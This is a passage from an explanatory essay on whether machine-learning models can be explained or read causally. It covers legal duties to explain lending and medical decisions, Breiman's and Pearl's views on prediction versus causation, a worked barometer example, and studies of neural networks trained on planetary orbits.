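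The FDA also partly addresses the problem that software changes after testing. Since the end of 2022, a manufacturer has been able to submit a plan that describes future changes and how it will test them. If the agency approves the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application.

In the EU, manufacturers of medical devices already need clinical evidence under separate legislation, and the AI Act will add its own duties in August 2028. The Act's right to an explanation, in Article 86, does not cover a system that is high-risk only because it is a medical device. A patient whose mammogram was scored by a neural network would therefore have no right to an explanation under that article, while a borrower who was refused a loan eventually would.

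### What the bank must produce

If the bank refused the applicant in December 2026, its obligations would be roughly as follows.

| | European Union | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Reasons for the applicant | On request, an intelligible account of which data the model used and how, perhaps with the changes that would have altered the result | The principal reasons in writing, or a notice of how to get them |
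| Chance to contest the decision | Review by a person if the decision was automated | No general right to a human review under Regulation B |
| Understanding of the model | Enough to give a true explanation; from 2 December 2027, staff able to interpret and override its output | Enough to identify the factors it actually scored; supervisors recommend more |
| Performance evidence | From 2 December 2027, stated accuracy levels and metrics | No required figure; supervisors recommend checking predictions against outcomes |
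| Trade secrets | Disclosure to an authority or court, which decides what she may see | The bank may keep the formula secret but not the principal reasons |

If the American bank also used a credit score from an outside agency, it would have to disclose that score and the main factors that lowered it. The CFPB noted in 2022 that the bank would still have to give its own reasons, because the score may be only one of the things it considered.

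### Scores alone and outright bans

In either jurisdiction, a bank that refuses a loan must provide more than a performance score, because even a perfect F-score does not give the applicant the reason for her refusal. The FDA comes closest to accepting test performance alone, but a manufacturer must also define the device's intended use, show that the evidence supports that use, and report serious problems after release. Under the AI Act, accuracy will be one of several requirements.

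None of these regimes bans opaque models as such. The AI Act prohibits some uses of AI, including social scoring and most emotion recognition at work, whether or not the model is interpretable. The American rule on credit comes closest to a ban. A lender can't lawfully use a model to refuse people if it can't find out which factors led to a refusal, because it couldn't write a lawful refusal letter. It may use the model if testing can identify those factors, even if nobody at the bank could explain how the model's thousands of trees combine them.

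## Can a model's structure be read as an account of the world?

A lender that gives "amount of debt" as its reason for refusing a loan is describing its model, and it can check the description by rerunning the model. People often go further and treat the parts of a model as facts about the world. In the late 1970s Breiman used a large decision tree built from court records to study why criminal cases in Colorado took so long. One branch separated District N, where delays were longer than elsewhere. He explained the tree to a meeting of judges without commenting on that branch, and afterward he overheard one tell another, "I knew those guys in District N were dragging their feet."

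The tree showed that cases in District N took longer, but not why. The district might have had more complicated cases or too few courtrooms, and the judge supplied the cause himself. Researchers do much the same when they interpret a large regression coefficient as a large effect, or present a model's most important inputs as the causes of the outcome.

### Explaining is a different task from predicting

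Shmueli (2011), in *To Explain or to Predict?*, argues that researchers often confuse explanation with prediction. In many disciplines, they use statistical models almost entirely for causal explanation and assume that a model that explains well must also predict well. The textbook *Loss Data Analytics* (2018) summarises both kinds of modelling. In explanatory modelling, researchers start from a theory, choose measurable variables to represent its concepts, collect data, test hypotheses and then draw conclusions about the theory. Predictive modelling applies a model or algorithm to data to predict new or future observations, and needs no theory.

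In explanatory work, researchers start with a causal claim and test it against data. Someone who fits a model for prediction and then infers causes from it has an untested causal claim. That claim can be badly wrong even when anyone can read the model, as a small example shows.

Let $Z$ be the air pressure on a given day, measured as a departure from average, and let $Y$ be a measure of how fine the weather is. Suppose pressure alone determines the weather, so $Y = 2Z$. A cheap barometer gives the reading $X = Z + U$, where $U$ is random error. $Z$ and $U$ are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1. An analyst who has only the barometer readings and the weather records regresses $Y$ on $X$ and gets

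$$\text{slope} = \frac{\text{Cov}(X,Y)}{\text{Var}(X)} = \frac{2}{2} = 1, \qquad R^2 = \frac{\text{Cov}(X,Y)^2}{\text{Var}(X)\,\text{Var}(Y)} = \frac{4}{2 \times 4} = \frac{1}{2}$$

The fitted model is $\hat{Y} = X$. It explains half of the variance in the weather, and it will do equally well on any large test set of days like these. But pushing the barometer's needle up by one point does not change the weather. The average of $Y$ on days when the reading is $x$, written $E[Y \mid X = x]$, is $x$, but its average if someone forces the reading to be $x$, written $E[Y \mid do(X = x)]$, is 0.

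More data of the same kind can't reveal the mistake. In another possible world, $X$ really does cause $Y$. There, $X$ has variance 2, and $Y$ equals $X$ plus independent noise of variance 2. If all the variables are normally distributed, the two worlds produce data with exactly the same distribution.

| | Slope | Variance explained | Change in $Y$ if someone raises $X$ by 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $Z$ causes both $X$ and $Y$ | 1 | 50% | 0 |
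| $X$ causes $Y$ | 1 | 50% | 1 |

Any given model, readable or opaque, gets the same score in both worlds. An experiment could tell the two worlds apart by setting $X$ at random and checking whether $Y$ changes.

Including the real cause among the inputs solves the problem only if the measurement is good. If the analyst has the exact pressure, the regression gives it a weight of 2 and the barometer a weight of 0. Suppose instead that the analyst has a second, rougher measurement of the pressure, $W$, whose error has variance 3. The best prediction from both is then

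$$\hat{Y} = \tfrac{6}{7}X + \tfrac{2}{7}W$$

Someone who reads $W$ as "the pressure" and $X$ as "the needle" would conclude that the needle matters three times as much as the pressure. These weights are correct for prediction because the needle is the better clue, and $W$ alone explains only 25% of the variance. Similarly, asthma predicted survival in the pneumonia model because patients with asthma received better care.

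### Equally good models with different stories

Breiman had a different objection to inferring causes from models. If a model represents nature poorly, conclusions drawn from it may be wrong, and he had little confidence in the goodness-of-fit tests statisticians used to detect such models. In a simulation with seven inputs, he gradually made the true relationship less linear. The standard tests did not reject a linear model until the relationship was extremely nonlinear.

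Many different models can pass a weak test. Breiman's simplest illustration is a regression with 30 candidate inputs, from which a statistician wants the best five. There are about 140,000 possible sets of five, and often many of them have an error within 1% of the lowest. Breiman wrote out three such equations. Only one input appears in more than one equation, and its coefficient is −0.6 in one and −13.2 in the other. A statistician who had found only one of these equations might have published its five inputs as the ones that matter.

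Other kinds of model behave the same way. Breiman trained a small neural network 100 times on data with three inputs, changing only the random starting weights, and found 32 distinct solutions with about the same test error. When he removed a random 2% or 3% of the training data, he could get a very different decision tree with almost the same accuracy. Other trees that split the cases differently may have been about as accurate as the one he showed the Colorado judges.

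Judging models by their predictions, as Breiman recommended, rules out those that fit badly, but it doesn't help us choose between models that predict equally well. It also doesn't help with the barometer, where the best possible predictor from $X$ still gives a false account of what $X$ does. Held-out tests also assume that new cases will resemble the test cases. In the retrospective *The Two Cultures*, the statistician Kass (2021) calls this assumption reasonable in many business and policy settings but "staggeringly strange" in most of science, where researchers want results that also hold in different experiments, with different equipment and sometimes in different species.

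Judea Pearl, a computer scientist known for his work on causation, revisited Breiman's paper two decades later in *Causally Colored Reflections on Leo Breiman's "Statistical Modeling"* (2020). He writes that he had first taken the two cultures to be descriptive and causal modelling, but now thinks that both are descriptive and only one is interpretable. A regression could be given a causal interpretation, but fitting it does not supply one.

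Pearl sorts questions into three levels, which he calls the ladder of causation: association (what we can infer about $Y$ from observing $X$), intervention (what happens to $Y$ if we change $X$) and counterfactuals (what would have happened to this case if $X$ had been different). Answering a question at one level requires information from that level or a higher one. Observations of barometers and weather belong to the lowest level, so an analyst can't use them alone to work out whether moving a barometer's needle would change the weather. The analyst also needs experimental data or an assumption about what causes what.

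Such an assumption can come from outside the model, and then the model doesn't have to be readable. If the analyst knows that $Z$ is the only common cause of $X$ and $Y$, and has measured it, the effect of setting $X$ follows from

$$P(y \mid do(x)) = \sum_z P(y \mid x, z)\,P(z)$$

An opaque network can estimate the probabilities on the right, while the causal model provides the interpretation. Pearl thinks this division of labour vindicates part of Breiman's argument, because analysts can safely leave the prediction to an uninterpretable algorithm once they have used a causal model to determine what to predict.

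Ying Nian Wu, a statistician, objected in an exchange that Pearl published with his essay. Wu thought that all models are for prediction, and that causal models merely predict under changed conditions. He grouped Ptolemy's circles upon circles, Newton's gravity and Einstein's relativity together as "illusions" learned from data to predict more data. Pearl replied that such a broad category doesn't help us decide which questions a model can answer. They largely agreed on the substance, and Wu eventually accepted that it matters whether a model predicts $P(y \mid x)$ or $P(y \mid do(x))$.

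### Measuring importance across all the good models

Rudin accepts Breiman's point that one well-fitting model may mislead, and proposes looking at all the models that fit well. *The Rashomon Importance Distribution* (Donnelly, Katta and colleagues, 2023) describes a method her group developed for this. The Rashomon set is the set of models whose error is close to the lowest, and an obvious summary of it is the range of importance that each variable has across those models. Donnelly and colleagues found that both this range and the size of the set change considerably when researchers resample the same data.

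Their method therefore repeats the whole exercise on many random resamples of the data. For each resample $b$ it finds the good models, $\mathcal{R}_b$, and measures how much each one relies on variable $j$. It then averages the results into a distribution. For any level of importance $k$,

$$\text{RID}_j(k) = \mathbb{E}_b\!\left[\frac{\text{number of models in } \mathcal{R}_b \text{ that give } j \text{ an importance of } k \text{ or less}}{\text{number of models in } \mathcal{R}_b}\right]$$

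A researcher can get an average importance for each variable and a range that contains, say, 95% of the distribution. In Breiman's example, this would probably show that most of the 14 inputs are important in some good models and irrelevant in others, which is less misleading than a list of five inputs.

Rudin describes the aim as measuring each variable's importance to the process that generated the data. The method removes only one source of false stories, the accident of which model a researcher happened to fit. Every good weather model limited to $X$ and $W$ relies mainly on the barometer, so the distribution would show with little uncertainty that the barometer is highly important. Agreement among models shows that a variable is useful for predicting an outcome, but a variable can be useful without causing that outcome.

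Rudin prefers matching for estimating the effect of changing one variable. A researcher takes a case, finds others that are almost identical except for that variable, and compares their outcomes. The reasoning is easy to follow because people can inspect the matched groups, and the conclusion doesn't depend on a single model. She thinks such methods can yield causal information "fairly reliably". They can if the matched cases are alike in everything relevant. If the analyst matches days on the rough measurement $W$, days whose barometer readings differ by one point still differ in weather by 6/7 of a point on average, so the needle seems to have a large effect on the weather. Matching on the exact pressure gives the correct answer of zero.

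Rudin also thinks people too often expect interpretable models to be causal. A model that predicts reoffending may use past crimes, which do not cause future ones. A court can still read the model and check it for errors without anyone claiming that it explains crime.

### Two networks trained on orbits

Very accurate opaque models raise a more hopeful possibility. If a network predicts some part of nature almost perfectly, perhaps it has learned the underlying law and researchers can extract it. Planetary orbits are a good test because physicists already know the answer. According to Newton's law of gravitation, two bodies with masses $m_1$ and $m_2$ at a distance $r$ attract each other with a force

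$$F = G\,\frac{m_1 m_2}{r^2}$$

where $G$ is a constant. Kepler had earlier described planets' orbits as ellipses, which predicts where a planet will be but not why.

Lemos, Jeffrey and colleagues (2022), in *Rediscovering orbital mechanics with machine learning*, recovered Newton's law of gravitation from real observations. They used NASA's records of 31 bodies (the Sun, the planets and the larger moons) at half-hour intervals from 1980 to 2013, and kept the last three years for testing. A small neural network took the positions and masses of two bodies and produced a vector that served as the force between them. The model was not given the masses, so it used an adjustable number for each one. To predict a body's acceleration, the program added up the vectors from all the other bodies and divided the total by the number standing in for that body's mass. Training adjusted the network and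 the masses together until the predicted accelerations matched the observed ones.

The researchers then used symbolic regression to look for a short formula that fitted 500 examples of the network's inputs and outputs. The search tried more than 100 million formulas, and the one with the best balance of accuracy and simplicity had the form of Newton's law. The masses the network had learned were off by 9.1% on average. When the researchers replaced the network with the formula and fitted the masses again, the average error fell to 1.6%. The formula also predicted orbits more accurately than the network.

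The researchers built much of Newton's physics into the model. It divided the total force by the mass, which is his second law of motion, and made the forces between each pair of bodies equal and opposite, which is his third. The researchers also assumed that the law is the same in every direction. The model had to learn from the data how the force depends on mass and distance. Lemos and colleagues acknowledge that the discovery was possible only because of these assumptions, and argue that nobody can discover a theory without some. Scientists working on an unknown law might build in the wrong assumptions.

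In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a network without such help. It was a transformer, the type of network behind language models, with 109 million parameters. They trained it on 10 million simulated solar systems, each a sequence of up to 1,000 positions. The simulations followed Newton's laws, but the network received only coordinates and learned to predict the next ones. On solar systems outside the training data, its $R^2$ was above 0.9999, and it could continue an orbit accurately for many steps.

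The researchers tested whether the network had learned Newtonian mechanics by training it a little further on new tasks. They reasoned that a network that had learned Newton's laws should, like a physicist who knows them, be able to work out a great deal from a few measurements. In one test they gave it the true force at 1% of the points on the orbits of our own solar system, and it predicted the force at the remaining points poorly. In another they trained it to predict the strength of the force across thousands of solar systems, then looked for a formula that fitted its predictions. They repeated the search on five samples and got five different laws, none of them Newton's and all of them nonsensical, including one in which the force depended only on the cosine of the cosine of a mass.

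A simple method could pass the tests. Given each body's true position, velocity and mass, it predicted the forces well, and the same search recovered Newton's law from its predictions in all five samples. A planet's own mass has almost no effect on its path around a star, so the network could not have learned that mass from the orbits. The researchers allowed for this by giving the network two force measurements from each test system. They conclude that it relied on rules of thumb that worked for its original task but not for new ones.

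They found something similar with the board game Othello. Networks trained on lists of moves almost always proposed legal ones. When the researchers trained a network further to reconstruct the board, it often put pieces in the wrong places, but the legal moves on its mistaken board were frequently the same as on the real one. The network had learned little about the board beyond what it needed to predict the next move.

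Lemos's network predicted accelerations with a relative squared error of about 0.2%, and its orbits drifted from the real ones after several months. Predictive accuracy therefore does not explain why only one of the two studies recovered the law. The main difference was the structure Lemos and colleagues had imposed, which meant the network could represent little other than a force.

### When the better predictor is the shallower one

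In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) investigated why Vafa's network had failed. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins, so the network had to learn that neighbouring bins are close together in space. It learned this only roughly, and a circular orbit became a fuzzy cloud in its internal representation. Without accurate positions, it couldn't compute distances or the forces that depend on them.

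Liu and colleagues trained new networks on simpler simulated orbits, entering the coordinates as ordinary numbers and adding a little noise to make the predictions more stable. They then varied how many past positions the network could use. They tested how well linear probes could recover either the gravitational force or the shape of the ellipse from the network's activations, as measured by $R^2$, where 1 is perfect.

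| Past positions available | Recovering the force | Recovering the ellipse | Error in predicting orbits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | About 0.9 | Higher |
| 100 | About 0.9 | 0.998 | Lower |

There is a simple reason for this pattern. If $r_t$ is the planet's position at step $t$, $a_t$ its acceleration and $\Delta t$ the time between steps, then approximately

$$r_{t+1} = 2r_t - r_{t-1} + a_t\,(\Delta t)^2$$

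A network given only the last two positions must compute the acceleration, which comes from the force. A network given 100 positions can fit an ellipse through them and continue the curve. Fitting many points also averages out noise, so the second network predicts better over long periods.

Someone who chose between these networks by test score would therefore have picked Kepler's account over Newton's. Neither is false, but Newton's law can also be used to predict what would happen if another star passed nearby, which an ellipse fitted to past positions cannot. Astronomers found Neptune in 1846 after using Newton's law to work out where an unseen planet must be to explain why Uranus was straying from its predicted path. Liu and colleagues speculate that the network with the short memory would also perform better in unfamiliar situations, but they did not test this.

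Their result has other limits. Gravity had the same strength in all of their simulated systems, so the force depended only on a planet's position, whereas the stars in Vafa's simulations had different masses. A network also doesn't necessarily use the information that a probe recovers from it. Finally, Liu and colleagues knew to look for forces and ellipses, and they point out that an automated scientist would need some way to find laws that nobody has thought of.

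### Is opacity what stands in the way?

In *Understanding from Machine Learning Models*, the philosopher Emily Sullivan asks whether scientists who choose opaque models give up understanding for some other benefit. Her answer, as she restates it in later work, is that opacity by itself need not prevent a model from explaining a phenomenon. The larger problem is what she calls link uncertainty, a lack of evidence connecting the model to the phenomenon.

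Two imaginary networks are equally opaque and equally accurate. One identifies skin cancer from photographs of moles, and the other predicts from photographs of faces who will repay a loan. Doctors have a great deal of independent evidence that a mole's colour and outline are related to cancer, so the first network could add to what they know about which visible features suggest cancer. Nobody has comparable evidence about faces and loans, and printing out the second network's weights would not supply it.

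Sullivan, in *Do ML models represent their targets?*, compares machine-learning models to the highly simplified "toy models" that scientists have long used. A physicist can learn about orbits by treating a planet as a single point because there is good evidence that a planet's size rarely affects its orbit. Jensen (2026) summarises Sullivan's view in *Uncertainties about Link Uncertainty*. Until researchers reduce the link uncertainty, a machine-learning model gives only a "how-possibly" explanation, an account of how the phenomenon might work.

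The barometer example supports Sullivan, because the barometer's model is perfectly transparent and the only uncertainty is about its link to the weather. But opacity can make that kind of link harder to establish. The skin-cancer network that D'Amour and colleagues described had relied on surgical ink, so evidence about moles and cancer is irrelevant to it. Researchers need to know which features a model relies on before they can gather evidence about those features. Sullivan allows for this, since she says that the high-level features behind a model's decisions matter, not the details of its calculations. For images, however, those features are hard to find.

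In *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery*, Eamon Duede (2022) avoids the difficulty by distinguishing between using a network's output to decide what to investigate and treating it as knowledge. In the first case, the output only points scientists to promising hypotheses, and they justify their eventual claims by other means. He argues that opacity matters only when the output itself is the claim that needs justifying.

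Suppose a network picks 100 compounds from a large library as possible antibiotics, and a laboratory tests each one on bacteria. The laboratory result is the evidence that a compound works, and it would be the same evidence if someone had picked the compounds at random. But the network's reliability affects how far to trust a positive result. Assume the test detects 80% of the compounds that work and wrongly passes 5% of those that don't.

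| | Picked at random | Picked by the network |
|---|---|---|
| Compounds that really work, out of 100 | 1 | 20 |
| Positive tests that are correct | 0.8 | 16 |
| Positive tests that are wrong | About 5 | 4 |
| Share of positive tests that are correct | 14% | 80% |

A laboratory that overestimated its network would trust too many of its positive results, but it could correct this by repeating the tests, without understanding the network. The argument requires the test to be independent, because a researcher who uses a network to find a pattern can't confirm it on the same data.

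Gambhir and colleagues hold that a genuine discovery must be both highly interpretable and connected to existing knowledge, which seems to conflict with Duede's view. They say AlphaFold, a network that predicts the shapes of proteins, meets neither condition, although they note that its design draws on biochemical knowledge. The two views are compatible if Duede's concerns a model's predictions and theirs concerns the model itself. Biologists can confirm a protein's predicted shape in the laboratory without understanding AlphaFold. The shape is then a discovery, even though the way AlphaFold arrived at it is not a theory of how proteins fold.

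Some scientists want to learn from the model by applying explanation methods such as SHAP. Oh (2024) argues in *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* that this can be legitimate. He distinguishes the natural phenomenon, the model that approximates it, and the explanation that approximates the model. Critics usually ask only whether the explanation matches the model. Oh says that scientists should judge both by how they relate to the phenomenon, and that an imperfect explanation can still suggest a true hypothesis about it.

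Like Zerilli and colleagues, he compares this with people's trust in human experts, whose stated reasons may not be their real ones. He also points out that scientists often learn from deliberate simplifications. He requires researchers to state the limits of an explanation and to test the hypotheses it suggests against new evidence.

The argument is sound under those conditions, but the explanation method only suggests the hypothesis, and the experiment justifies it. A hypothesis that survives a good experiment is credible wherever it came from. Oh also limits his defence to methods that capture meaningful patterns in a model's behaviour, and he cites research in which many popular methods did no better than assigning importance at random. Even a perfect explanation of a perfect predictor can mislead. For the barometer, SHAP would correctly show that the prediction depends entirely on the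 needle, although the needle has no effect on the weather.

### Chomsky and Norvig on whether prediction is science

These disputes have a well-known precedent in linguistics. At a 2011 symposium for MIT's 150th anniversary, the linguist Noam Chomsky criticised researchers who used statistics to imitate language without trying to understand it. He considered their notion of success, which "interprets success as approximating unanalyzed data," new in the history of science. On this view, we might learn nothing about language from a program that predicts the next word very well, just as we could use a long enough record of the sky to predict the planets' movements without any theory of gravity.

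Peter Norvig, then Google's director of research, replied to Chomsky in the essay *On Chomsky and the Two Cultures of Statistical Learning*, borrowing Breiman's title to describe the disagreement. According to course slides from the MIT Media Lab (2015), Norvig said Chomsky had claimed, among other things, that engineering success is irrelevant to science, that statistical models are incomprehensible and provide no insight, and that they had been proven incapable of learning language. Norvig agreed that engineering success is not the goal or the measure of science. But he considered it evidence, though not proof, of a scientifically successful model, because it showed that something was working right. He thought that science needs both facts and theories, and that Chomsky put too much weight on theories.

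Chatbots now write fluent, grammatical text, so statistical models can evidently learn to produce language. Norvig was right about that, but the chatbots' success does not explain how children learn to speak, which is closer to what Chomsky wanted to know. The orbit studies support parts of both positions. Vafa's network predicted almost perfectly with no usable theory behind it, which is the kind of success Chomsky had in mind. Lemos and colleagues, however, reached Newton's law by first training a network to predict well, so accurate prediction was a step towards a theory.

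Norvig's "evidence but not proof" seems right, and the strength of the evidence depends on what the model predicts. Predicting more cases from the same source is weak evidence for a theory, since such predictions can also be made with an ellipse, a rule of thumb or a barometer. Correct predictions about conditions unlike those in the training data are much stronger evidence, because accounts that fit the old data equally well will often make different predictions about the new conditions.

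### What evidence supports a story about causes

People who interpret a model may be making any of several claims, and each needs its own kind of evidence.

| Claim | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| The model relies on $X$ | Changing $X$ in the input changes the output |
| $X$ helps to predict $Y$ | Good models generally rely on $X$, and predict well on new data |
| Changing $X$ would change $Y$ | An experiment that sets $X$ at random, or observational data plus well-supported assumptions about common causes |
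| The formula describes how $Y$ comes about | Correct predictions in varied new conditions where rival accounts predict something else |

Reading a model gives direct evidence only for the claim about reliance. It can also suggest the other claims, and if the model is readable, experts can judge whether these are plausible or absurd. But plausible claims still need to be tested, as the judge's remark about District N shows.

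When experiments are impossible, as they often are, careful researchers look for ways their conclusion could be wrong. Kass's example is a 1964 study by the statisticians Frederick Mosteller and David Wallace. Twelve of the *Federalist* papers, essays arguing for the US Constitution, were by either Alexander Hamilton or James Madison, and historians disagreed about which. Mosteller and Wallace compared the use of 165 words in the disputed papers with their use in 70 papers whose authors historians agreed on. The evidence favoured Madison decisively for ten of the disputed papers and strongly for the other two.

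After finding a model that fitted, the researchers checked whether a few words had too much influence, whether the data contained errors and whether the result depended on treating words as independent. They also tried simpler methods with different assumptions, examined other writings by the two men, and devoted two pages to the possibility of fraud. Kass says that his colleagues tell doctoral students to find out what it takes to "break" a model in this way, and then to reconsider their conclusions. He doesn't expect every study to be as thorough, but he thinks all of them should take roughly the same steps.

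Colorado could have investigated District N in a similar way. Officials could have compared its cases with cases elsewhere that involved similar charges, numbers of defendants and lawyers' workloads. If the delays remained, they could have moved some judges between districts and seen whether the delays moved with them. If the delays had stayed in District N after its judges left, something else about the district would probably have been the cause.
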